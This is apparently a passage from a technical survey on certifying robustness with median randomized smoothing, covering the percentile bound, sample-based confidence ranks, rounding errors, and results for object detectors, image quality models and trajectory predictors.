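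The swapping argument is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test which of two distributions produced a sample. Cohen and colleagues used the lemma to certify classifiers, and their version is enough for step 3 because the function there is always 0 or 1. The mean bound needs an extension to functions that take any value between 0 and 1, which two groups proved independently. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, replaced each value with a random yes or no, so that 0.7 became a yes with probability 0.7, and then applied the existing lemma. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, limited the slope of the smoothed function at every point. Chiang and colleagues obtained the mean bound by rescaling the interval [l, u] to [0, 1].

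Both groups state the result as a Lipschitz property, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. Here, Φ⁻¹(S(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that this limit depends on the noise alone, and that the base function need only be measurable, a technical condition that any computer program meets in practice.

The certificate in the example also depends on working with Φ⁻¹ of the probability. Salman and colleagues prove a simpler limit on the probability itself, which can change by at most about 0.8 for a perturbation of length σ. For a perturbation of 1.44σ, that limit allows a change of 1.15, so it would give no certificate in the example, because no probability can change by more than 1.

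### Base models that reach the bound

The certificate cannot be narrower without more information about the base model, because some models reach its ends. The simplest is a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Suppose the weight vector w has length 40. Noise with σ = 0.25 then gives normal outputs with standard deviation 40 × 0.25 = 10, as in the example. An attacker who moves the input by 0.36 in the direction of w raises every noisy output by 40 × 0.36 = 14.4. This raises the median from 320 to 334.4, the top of the certified range, while an equal move in the opposite direction lowers it to 305.6, the bottom.

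For outputs with another distribution, a base model reaches the bound if its output depends only on position along the attack direction and never decreases in that direction. If such a model can return only a few distinct values, its output rises like a staircase, with the boundaries between steps perpendicular to the attack direction. Kumar and colleagues found that a staircase is also the worst case for their bound on the mean. A real network is unlikely to have this shape, and its median may move much less than the certificate allows, but one cannot determine its shape from its outputs at one input.

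Smoothing does not make a linear model more robust. The median of the model's noisy outputs is its output on the clean input, so the smoothed model and the base model are identical. For example, the model with 10,000 inputs and a weight of 0.01 on each has a weight vector of length 1. Its prediction rose by 3 when an attacker raised every input by 0.03, a perturbation of length 3. The smoothed prediction rises by the same amount, which the certificate for ε = 3 correctly allows for. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing also leaves a linear classifier with two labels unchanged, and that the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary.

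Smoothing helps with a different weakness, abrupt changes in the base model's output over a short distance. Suppose a detector returns about 320 almost everywhere around x, but returns 600 in a small pocket that contains 1% of the noisy copies. If the pocket lies close to x, a tiny perturbation shifts the base model's output by 280 pixels. The same perturbation barely changes the share of noisy copies that land in the pocket, so the median stays near 320.

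### Outputs without limits

The percentile theorem does not depend on l or u, so it applies to models whose outputs have no known limits. Chiang and colleagues give the example of noisy outputs that follow a standard normal distribution. These outputs can take any value, so the mean bound gives no information, but the median stays within ε/σ of zero. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which forecasts where pedestrians will walk, uses mean smoothing for models with limits on their outputs and offers median smoothing for those without.

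The same requirement arises for sums of many outputs. *CROP* (2021) certifies the total reward that a game-playing agent collects over an episode while an attacker perturbs what it observes. Its certificate for the average reward includes a penalty proportional to the gap between the smallest and largest possible totals, while its certificate for a percentile is a value taken from a sorted list of sampled totals and does not use that gap.

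The certificate tolerates fewer outliers than the median does, because it also depends on the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose that 5% of the noisy outputs in the example jump to a million while the rest keep their normal distribution. The median moves to 320.7, and the certificate becomes 305.9 to 339.4, which is still useful. If 10% of them jump, the median moves only to about 321.4, but the 92.5th percentile is now a million, and so is the upper end of the certificate. An attack could in principle move enough noisy copies into the region with these huge outputs to carry the median there. The share of one-sided outliers that a certificate can tolerate is Φ(−ε/σ), so it shrinks as the assumed attacker gets stronger.

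### Returning a value that the base model can produce

An average can be a number that the base model would never return. If a detector finds an object with its edge at 100 in half the noisy copies and a different object with its edge at 500 in the other half, the mean is 300, where there may be nothing. A percentile would be either 100 or 500. A model that returns whole numbers, such as a count or the index of a label, also still returns whole numbers after median smoothing. Chiang and colleagues smoothed a continuous curve with each method and found that the median generally stayed closer to the original, while the mean was too high at one point and too low at another.

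This property holds for each output separately. Chiang and colleagues smooth the coordinates of a box one at a time, so the medians may come from different boxes. Suppose three noisy copies give boxes with left and right edges at 100 and 300, 150 and 400, and 200 and 250. The median left edge is 150 and the median right edge is 300, but none of the three boxes has both.

With only two possible outputs, median smoothing becomes majority voting. If the model returns 100 for a share P of the noisy copies and 500 for the rest, with P above one half, the median is 100. It provably stays at 100 for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(P), the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues derived for a classifier. With P = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.41, so the certified lower and upper bounds for ε = 0.36 are both 100. With P = 0.6, the radius is only 0.06, and the bounds for the same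 ε are 100 and 500.

### The effect of σ

Raising σ brings the two percentiles closer to the median, because the same attack is shorter relative to the noise. It usually also spreads out the outputs, because the base model receives noisier inputs. For normal outputs with standard deviation s, the certificate extends ε × s/σ on each side of the median, so raising σ narrows it only if s grows more slowly than σ. The table shows how large s can be at each σ before the certificate for ε = 0.36 extends more than 14.4 on each side.

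| σ | Percentiles that bound the median | Largest s for a certificate of ±14.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.2 and 99.8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 23.6 and 76.4 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 35.9 and 64.1 | 40 |

For a linear model, s is proportional to σ, so changing the noise level does not affect the certificate. If doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised s from 10 to 15, the certificate would narrow from ±14.4 to ±10.8. If it raised s to 30, perhaps because the detector had begun to miss the object in the noise, the certificate would widen to ±21.6. The theorem does not determine which of these will happen, so a designer has to measure the outputs at several noise levels. Those measurements come from a finite sample of noisy copies, so every certificate needs a further margin for sampling error.

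*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* reports that a larger σ tightens the bounds but makes the forecasts less accurate. The 67% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on unattacked ImageNet images was for σ = 0.25, and it fell to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. A designer can't avoid this tradeoff simply by letting σ vary from one input to the next, because the proof compares the same noise around x and around x + δ. If an attacker could change σ by perturbing the input, step 3 would no longer hold.

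## Computing the bounds from a finite number of noisy samples

The theorem bounds the median using percentiles of the base model's outputs under noise, but nobody can compute those percentiles exactly for a neural network. In the bounding-box example, where σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the upper end of the certificate is the 92.5th percentile. If a user runs the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of the image and takes the 1,850th smallest output, that estimate will fall below the true percentile about half the time, making the certificate too narrow. The user can avoid this by choosing an output far enough out that it almost certainly lies beyond the true percentile.

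Chiang and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Fix the number of copies n, the noise level σ, the perturbation size ε and the confidence level.
2. Compute a lower and an upper rank from those four numbers.
3. Draw n independent samples of noise, add each to the input, and run the base model on every copy.
4. Sort the outputs. The middle one is the prediction, and the outputs at the two ranks are the ends of the certificate.

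Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence for each end. With the example's σ and ε, the ranks are 102 and 1,899.

### Choosing the ranks

Let t be the true upper percentile. Each noisy output independently falls below t with probability p₊ = Φ(ε/σ), so the number of outputs below t follows a binomial distribution. In the example, t is 334.4 and p₊ is about 0.925.

Write K_q for the q-th smallest output. K_q is below t exactly when at least q outputs are below t, so it is a valid upper bound when that number is q − 1 or less. The probability of this is

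Pr(K_q ≥ t) = Σ C(n, i) · p₊^i · (1 − p₊)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs out of n. The upper rank is the smallest q that makes this sum at least 0.99999. By symmetry, the lower rank is n + 1 − q.

The formula printed in Chiang and colleagues' paper sums from 1 to q, but it should stop at q − 1. With 2,000 copies, this error only changes the upper rank from 1,899 to 1,898. With ten copies, the printed formula would give almost complete confidence that the largest output is a bound, when the true confidence is 54%.

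The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the output distribution. If the outputs are discrete and several equal t, the chance of falling strictly below t is at most p₊, which can only raise the confidence. The calculation also works with infinite values, because it uses only their rank. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) uses such intervals for experiments in which some results are recorded as infinity.

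The next table shows how much sampling widens the certificate when the outputs are normal with standard deviation 10. With exact percentiles, the certificate would extend 14.4 pixels on each side of the median.

| Noisy copies | Ranks | Typical distance from the median to each end |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 1 and 148 | 26 |
| 500 | 15 and 486 | 18.8 |
| 2,000 | 102 and 1,899 | 16.4 |
| 100,000 | 7,141 and 92,860 | 14.7 |

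Sampling also makes the certificate less tolerant of outliers. With exact percentiles, it stayed useful when 5% of the outputs jumped to a million. Among 2,000 copies, about 100 would be such outliers, and in roughly 44% of runs the 1,899th value would be one of them, making the upper end a million.

The certificate covers the true median of the smoothed model, but the user receives the median of a sample. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) gives the sample median's approximate standard error as 1/(2√n · f), where f is the density of the outputs at the median. In the example, this is 0.28 pixels for 2,000 copies and 1.25 pixels for 100. The error is larger when few outputs lie near the median, as when the detector alternates between two objects. A prediction on an attacked input can therefore fall slightly outside the certified bounds without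 contradicting the theorem.

The confidence level also depends on the base model treating each noisy copy independently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards, so its certificates would be worthless. A video tracker that remembers earlier frames could violate the same condition.

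### How sampling limits the radius

The highest upper bound that a sample can supply is its largest output. This fails only if all n outputs are below t, which has probability p₊ⁿ. At 99.999% confidence, a finite upper bound therefore requires p₊ⁿ ≤ 0.00001, or

n ≥ ln(0.00001) / ln(p₊).

| ε/σ | Upper percentile | Smallest n for a finite upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 92.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 501 |
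| 3 | 99.87 | 8,523 |
| 4 | 99.997 | about 363,500 |

With fewer copies, the only available upper bound is the known limit on the model's output, if it has one. Even with these minimum numbers of copies, the certificate's upper bound is the largest sampled output, so a single outlier can determine it.

The formula also limits the radius that a given number of copies can certify. With 2,000 copies, ε/σ cannot exceed about 2.53, so the largest certifiable perturbation at σ = 0.25 is 0.63. Using 100,000 copies raises this only to 0.92. The limit applies even if the base model returns 320 on every copy, because a finite sample cannot rule out a rare region where the model returns something else.

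Classifiers have the same cap. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses this cap to explain why graphs of certified accuracy often drop sharply at the largest radii. In Voráček and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one classifier with σ = 0.25 was correct and certified on 47% of images at radius 0.75 and on none at radius 1. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, they could not certify any radius above 0.95. A larger σ raises the cap but makes the inputs noisier.

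### Several outputs at once

A bounding box has four coordinates, and Chiang and colleagues treat the box's label as a fifth. Each has a lower and an upper bound, so ten bounds must all hold at once. They set 99.999% confidence for each coordinate's bounds separately, which is a weaker guarantee than 99.999% confidence for the whole box.

The simplest correction adds up the failure probabilities. If ten bounds each fail with probability at most 0.001%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.01%. This limit holds even when the failures are related, so it applies although all ten bounds come from the same noisy copies. For an image with 20 boxes, the limit is 0.2%.

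To get 99.999% confidence for a whole box, the user divides the allowed failure probability by ten and computes each bound at 99.9999%. This widens the bounds only slightly. With 2,000 copies, the upper rank rises from 1,899 to 1,904, and the typical distance to each end grows from 16.4 to 16.6 pixels. The minimum number of copies for a finite bound rises from 148 to 178.

### The cost of a prediction

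Running the detector on 2,000 copies requires 2,000 times as much computation per evaluation, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. The regression certificate in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses 10,000 copies per input, and 100,000 is standard for classifiers. In Voráček and Hein's tests, 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image took about 10 seconds on a single graphics processor. Ten thousand copies of one larger ImageNet photograph took about 9 seconds, and either delay would be too long for a camera on a moving vehicle.

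Many inputs need far fewer copies if the user only needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the median will stay at or below 340. By the theorem's proof, it will if at least 92.5% of the outputs on the original input are at or below 340. If none of the first 148 outputs exceeds 340, the user can answer yes with 99.999% confidence. If half of them do, more copies are very unlikely to show this.

The user cannot keep sampling until the answer is favourable, because every extra check of the data adds another chance of a false certificate. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) allows up to s rounds of increasing size and gives each round 1/s of the total failure probability. Voráček removes the need to fix the number of rounds. One of his methods checks the data only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives the k-th check a share 1/(k(k +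 1)) of the failure probability. These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the sampling continues. Both methods are for classifiers, but they estimate the proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, so they should also work for this form of the regression problem.

Another way to save time is to add the noise later in the model. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, certify models that score image quality. They run the large part of the network once, add noise to its features, and run only a small final module on the 2,000 noisy versions. They report that this cut prediction time by 99.5% compared with existing methods, but by only 20.6% when the model also produced a certificate. Certification requires computing how strongly the features respond to changes in the image. They estimate that response with a linear approximation, so the radius for the image is not strictly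 proved.

### Denoising and training on noise

Most models are trained on few heavily noisy inputs, and their outputs vary widely on such inputs. Chiang and colleagues therefore put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the detector. They add noise to copies of the image, then the denoiser cleans each copy and the detector processes the result.

The theorem holds for any base model, including a denoiser and detector combined, which together form one function from an image to a set of numbers. The attacker still perturbs the image before the noise is added. If the denoiser reduces the spread of the outputs in the example from 10 to 5, the exact certificate narrows from ±14.4 to ±7.2, with σ, ε and the two percentiles unchanged.

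A poor denoiser cannot make the certificate false, but it can make the prediction worse or the certificate wider. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes this problem for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Running many steps is slow and lets errors build up, so the denoised image can differ substantially from the clean one. A single denoising step avoids much of that computation. Speed matters because the denoiser has to run on every noisy copy, so *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which applies median smoothing to image quality scores, uses a small, seven-layer denoiser.

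Another approach is to train the base model itself on noisy inputs paired with the correct outputs, so that it learns to give similar answers despite the noise. This needs no extra network at prediction time, but it requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute for object detectors and is impossible for a model available only through an online service. Denoising works in both cases. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) reports that denoising gave classifiers nearly the certified accuracy of noise-trained ones when the denoiser's designers had full access to the classifier, but that a gap remained without that access.

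The two approaches can also overlap. *Stochastic BIQA* trains its denoiser and quality model together, using one noisy copy per image, so using more copies for prediction does not increase the training computation.

### When rounding makes a certificate false

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers to limited precision. Voráček and Hein showed that this rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. After rounding, the copies of each input can take only certain values, and these may differ between the two inputs. For images with thousands of values, the two sets of noisy copies can have almost no overlap.

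To demonstrate the problem, they built a classifier that responds to traces left by rounding. The standard procedure certified it at a radius of 1.26, although a perturbation of about 0.8 changed its prediction. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a model to obtain false certificates on a known test set. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that accidental failures are rare but does not rule them out.

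Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied rounding in the calculation of the radius itself. For linear classifiers, a simple formula gives the exact radius, so no attack inside it should succeed. They still found such attacks on about half of their random linear classifiers when they measured perturbations with ordinary computer arithmetic, and on about 5% when they used a strict upper bound on the perturbation's length.

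Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on up to 21% of the images certified by randomized smoothing, but the evidence for this result is much weaker because it came from only 100 noisy copies per image. With 10,000 copies at the same noise level, the rate fell to under 5%. Sampling error would produce such a drop, but rounding error would not necessarily do so. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack, and argue that trying many candidate perturbations would eventually produce an apparent success by chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the attacks interact with the certificate's permitted failure rate.

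Rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably correct for it. Jin and colleagues replace each number with an interval that contains its exact value, round the ends outward at every step, and report the lower end of the resulting interval for the radius. This stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers. The method does not by itself correct errors in the noisy copies, and tracking tiny errors through a deep network can produce bounds too loose to use.

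Voráček and Hein repair the sampling step by rounding every noisy copy to a fixed grid, such as the 256 brightness levels of an image extended at both ends, and treating this rounding as part of the base model, as with a denoiser. They then calculate the exact probability of each grid value and draw the rounded copies directly, using random bits that behave like fair coin tosses. This avoids ordinary rounded addition and the traces it can leave. The argument should also cover median smoothing, because its proof applies the same bound to a yes-or-no function.

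On the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25, the repaired method certified 60.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the standard one. When all images shared one set of noise samples, the repaired method took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the standard one. It took about 32 seconds when each image had its own samples. Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent. For inputs that do not lie on a grid, such as weather measurements, the user rounds the input, certifies the rounded version, and subtracts the distance between the two from the radius. For 3,072 numbers rounded to the nearest thousandth, that distance is at most about 0.028.

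## Median smoothing in object detection, image quality scoring and motion prediction

The percentile theorem applies only to a base model that returns a fixed set of numbers in a fixed order, and its certificate is narrow only if each number varies little under noise. An image quality model meets the first condition because it returns one score, but an object detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy of the image to the next.

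### Turning a list of boxes into fixed outputs

A detector starts with many candidate boxes, each with a label and an objectness score, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. A filtering step drops the boxes with low scores. It then keeps the highest-scoring box, removes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Chiang and colleagues treat the whole process as part of the base model. Each box on the final list has five numbers, four for its edges and one for its label.

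Suppose an image contains a dog and two cars. On one noisy copy, the detector returns the dog, car A and car B, in that order. On another, it misses the dog and returns only the cars. If a program copies each list into numbered slots, the first slot holds the dog on one copy and car A on the other. The left-edge coordinate in that slot then jumps from the dog's to car A's, although the detector found both cars in the same place each time.

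Chiang and colleagues reduce these jumps with three operations:

- **Sorting** puts the boxes in a consistent order, either by objectness or by the position of their centres.
- **Binning** divides the boxes into groups with separate slots. The groups can follow the labels, the nine cells of a 3 by 3 grid over the image, or both. With label bins, a missing dog has no effect on the slots for cars.
- **Padding** fills every unused slot with infinity, so that each noisy copy produces the same number of values.

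Infinity works here because percentiles depend only on rank. With 2,000 copies, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the certificate uses the 102nd and 1,899th values. A slot therefore has finite upper bounds only if the detector fills it on at least 1,899 copies (about 95%). Its lower bounds are finite if it is filled on at least 102 copies (about 5%). If the share lies between those two figures, the certificate cannot rule out an attack that makes the box appear or disappear.

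### Certifying a box by its worst overlap

The standard measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, or IoU. This is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Chiang and colleagues count a box as certifiably correct if its label cannot change and its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 wherever its edges fall within their certified ranges.

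Finding the lowest possible IoU takes only 16 calculations. If the other three edges stay fixed, moving one edge away from its true position never raises the IoU. The IoU is therefore lowest when every edge is at one end of its range, and four edges with two ends each give 16 boxes. If the ranges of opposite edges overlap, the box could shrink to nothing, so the lowest IoU is 0.

For example, suppose a detector places a 100 by 100 pixel box exactly right, and each edge is certified to within ±14.4 pixels. In the worst case, all four edges move inward, leaving a box 71.2 pixels wide and high with an IoU of 0.507, which just passes. With the sampling margin for 2,000 copies, the certificate typically extends to ±16.4 pixels, and the worst IoU drops to 0.45, which fails. Even a perfectly placed square box needs every edge certified to within about 15% of its width, so small objects are much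 harder to certify.

### Results for detectors

Chiang and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, on the 5,000 test images of MS-COCO, which contains everyday photographs with labelled objects. They used the settings above and a pretrained denoiser, without retraining the detector.

They measured accuracy with average precision (AP). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the objectness threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Certified AP counts only certifiably correct boxes as correct, and its precision is the number of these boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that an attack might produce.

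Without smoothing, YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.66%. The table gives the results after smoothing.

| Binning | Sorting | Denoiser | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Objectness | Yes | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | Location | Yes | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Location | Location | Yes | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Label | Location | Yes | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location and label | Location | Yes | 32.04% | 4.18% |
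| Location and label | Location | No | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Aligning the boxes better more than tripled certified AP without changing the detector or the noise. The denoiser raised it more than ninefold. A more accurate base detector did not help. Smoothing reduced Mask R-CNN's AP from 51.28% to 30.53% and Faster R-CNN's from 50.47% to 29.89%. Their certified APs were 1.67% and 1.54%, compared with 4.21% for YOLOv3.

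The certified figure combines recall and precision. At the strictest objectness threshold, 0.8, the smoothed YOLOv3 found 20.87% of the true objects and had certifiably correct boxes for 11.44%, more than half of those it found. Precision fell much further, from 91.93% to a certified 29.73%, because every slot that an attack might fill counts as a possible false detection.

The way AP was measured also lowers the smoothed scores. Chiang and colleagues used only five objectness thresholds and took the area under the resulting steps, which gives a lower limit on certified AP. Their published precision and recall values show that the 32.04% was calculated the same way. If the 48.66% comes from a full curve, as is usual, the coarser measurement accounts for part of the drop in AP.

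A stronger attacker also reduces precision faster than recall. The next results are for 500 of the images at an objectness threshold of 0.8.

| ε | Certified recall | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.1% | 89.3% |
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.36 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 15.8% |

With exact percentiles, an attack at ε = 0.10 can fill a slot only if the detector already fills it on at least 34% of the noisy copies. At ε = 0.50, about 2% is enough, so the count includes many occasional false detections.

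### What the failed attack shows

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their best smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which interferes with a detector's classification stage. The attack took 20 steps and estimated each step's direction from five noisy samples. It reduced recall by only 1.1%, while the certificate allows recall to fall by nearly half. They concluded that the certificate is probably quite loose.

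This is plausible because the certificate assumes that all four edges can reach their worst positions at once, although no single perturbation may be able to do this. The certificate also allows for the staircase-shaped base model that reaches the theorem's limits, and a trained detector is unlikely to resemble that model.

But the attack is weak evidence of how loose the certificate is. Five samples give only a rough estimate of how a median over 2,000 copies will respond, and DAG was not designed to shift edges or add false boxes. The lowest recall an attacker can cause lies between the certified value and the value under this attack, and a stronger attack could narrow that gap. Chiang and colleagues consider certified AP at this level far too low for real applications.

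### Scoring image quality

Image quality models predict the score people would give an image. A full-reference model compares the image with an original, and a no-reference model uses only the image. Video services use these models for quality control, and public benchmarks use them to rank image-processing software.

This gives developers a reason to inflate scores. If a benchmark relies on a vulnerable model, a developer can rise in the ranking by adding a faint pattern that raises the score without making the image look better. Scores can also be inflated without an attacker, because software trained to maximise a quality score may learn to produce visible artefacts that raise it.

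*Stochastic BIQA* takes the median score over 2,000 noisy copies of an image, passing each copy through a denoiser before the quality model scores it. The quality model stays fixed while the denoiser is trained. The training penalises differences from the clean pixels, pairs of images ordered differently from human rankings, and differences from the model's score for the clean image.

The tests covered five no-reference models and three collections of photographs scored by people. In the stronger of two settings, σ was 0.18 and ε was 0.36. The table gives the loss in rank correlation with human scores, followed by the average width of the certificate as a share of the model's score range. A rank correlation of 1 means the model puts the images in the same order as people do.

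| Method | KonIQ | CLIVE | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median without a denoiser | 0.38, 5.3% | 0.43, 5.5% | 0.25, 4.9% |
| Median with a general denoiser | 0.14, 6.8% | 0.06, 8.3% | 0.04, 7.6% |
| *Stochastic BIQA* | 0.09, 4.3% | 0.04, 7.1% | 0.02, 6.3% |

Median smoothing without a denoiser gave narrower certificates than median smoothing with a general denoiser on all three collections, but its scores were much less useful. Heavy noise makes every photograph look bad, so the scores bunch together and no longer separate good images from poor ones. The width of a certificate is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy of the scores.

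*Stochastic BIQA* compared the certificates with a real attack on 100 KonIQ images, using 1,000 optimisation steps per image. At ε = 0.36, the attack raised the undefended models' scores by an average of 5.04% of their range, while the certificate limited any increase in the smoothed score to 2.08%. The measured increase in the smoothed score was 0.14%, but the attack had optimised its perturbations against the undefended models, so an attacker who targeted the smoothed models might do better.

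The published certificates may be slightly too narrow. *Stochastic BIQA* gives 3.295 as the largest usable ε/σ for 2,000 copies, which leaves no margin for sampling error. Including a margin for 99.999% confidence lowers the limit to about 2.53. If the certificates also omit this margin, those in the stronger setting should be about 15% wider for normally distributed scores.

These perturbations are also very small. On a colour image of 512 by 384 pixels, an attacker with ε = 0.36 could change at most about 8,400 of the 590,000 brightness values by one step out of 255 each. Smoothing an image of this size took about 300 times as long as scoring it once, on a machine with seven data-centre graphics processors.

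A smoothed score can also be a better training target. In one test, software cleaned up 100 noisy images by maximising a quality score, with a small penalty for changing the pixels. The average pixel error was 0.173 with the undefended score and 0.159 with the score from *Stochastic BIQA*, which used only 100 noisy copies for this purpose.

### Adding the noise to features instead of pixels

Pixel noise hides the fine textures and compression faults that a model uses to judge image quality. FS-IQA, the method of Shumitskaya and colleagues, therefore adds noise to the model's features rather than to the pixels. A small module condenses the output of the backbone, the large part of the network, into 512 features between 0 and 1. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to these features, a scoring module rates each noisy version, and the median score is the prediction.

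The percentile theorem then bounds the score for any change in the features up to a given length, which FS-IQA sets equal to σ. The bounds are therefore the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, before any sampling margin. But an attacker changes pixels, so the method also has to bound how far a change in the image can move the features.

It estimates this with the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. The Jacobian's largest singular value, L, is the largest possible ratio of the change in the features to a very small change in the image. If L is 5 and σ is 0.25, an image perturbation of length 0.05 should move the features by at most 0.25. The radius for the image is therefore σ/L.

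However, L describes the backbone only at the original image. If the features change slowly there but jump a short distance away, the estimated radius is too large. Pixel noise protects against such jumps, but FS-IQA adds its noise after the backbone, where it cannot smooth them out. A strict certificate would need an upper bound on L throughout the neighbourhood of the image, which is hard to compute for a large network. FS-IQA does not certify an image when L is below 0.001, because the estimated radius would be unreasonably large. This happened for 1.5% of images.

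Shumitskaya and colleagues compared the methods on three no-reference models using the KonIQ images. The middle columns of the table show rank correlation with human scores at three noise levels.

| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time with a certificate | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median without a denoiser | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| *Stochastic BIQA* | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
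| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

The speed advantage without a certificate is clear, but the accuracy comparison is less fair than it looks. A σ of 0.5 for features between 0 and 1 does not offer the same protection as a σ of 0.5 for pixels, so methods in the same column may be certified against very different attacks. FS-IQA also retrains its scoring module on human scores, while plain median smoothing requires no training. A fairer test would compare accuracy at the same image radius and certificate width. Shumitskaya and colleagues plot width against radius, but only for their own method. At a given radius, the quality model KonCept had narrower bounds than the HyperIQA model at every noise level.

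They also tested perturbations larger than the certified radius, using a ten-step attack on 100 images. The undefended KonCept's scores rose by up to 60%, while FS-IQA's fell as the images got worse. This is encouraging, but ten steps is a short attack, and the certificate does not cover perturbations of that size.

### Predicting where people and vehicles will move

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of a pedestrian or vehicle and forecasts its movement over the next few seconds. An attacker who drives slightly unusually could cause a self-driving car to misjudge whether the attacker will turn or give way. Errors in the car's own tracking can have the same effect.

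In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing with the mean of 20 noisy copies. Their attacker knows the model and adjusts a vehicle's past accelerations and steering to maximise the forecast error, within limits that keep the motion physically possible. They tested the predictors Trajectron++ and ADAPT on left turns from a driving simulator (L-GAP) and real traffic at German roundabouts (rounD). They added noise either to the recorded positions or to the accelerations and steering that produced them.

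The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions, with the attack's size limit at the top of each column. The smoothed rows use each predictor's most consistent setting without retraining, which was the lowest level of position noise for Trajectron++ and the lowest level of control noise for ADAPT.

| Data and predictor | Smoothed | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
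|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | No | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | Yes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 2.02 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | No | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | Yes | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | No | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | Yes | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| rounD, ADAPT | No | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
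| rounD, ADAPT | Yes | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under every attack in the table, but by very different amounts. It hardly helped Trajectron++ on L-GAP. On rounD it cut the same predictor's error under attack by more than half, but nearly tripled its error without an attack. Heavy control noise, however, raised Trajectron++'s error on rounD under the smallest attack from 4.99 m to 10.60 m. Training on light control noise worked much better, with an error of 0.49 m under the same attack and 0.38 m without one.

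Schumann and colleagues did not calculate certificates, and suggest that future work check whether the available guarantees are tight enough to be useful. It is also unclear whether their attacker optimised against the smoothed predictor or only the base model, so these figures may overstate the protection.

### Certified paths for pedestrians

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* had already applied medians to this task in 2024. It smooths each coordinate of the 4.8-second forecast separately and certifies against perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.1 m over nine past positions. This bound covers moving one position by 10 cm, or all nine by about 3.3 cm each.

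The certified error in the next table is the greatest distance between the true final position and any point within the certified bounds. The last column gives the share of cases in which another pedestrian is inside the bounds around the predicted path.

| Predictor | Final error | Final error after smoothing | Certified final error | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 49% |
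| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 57% |

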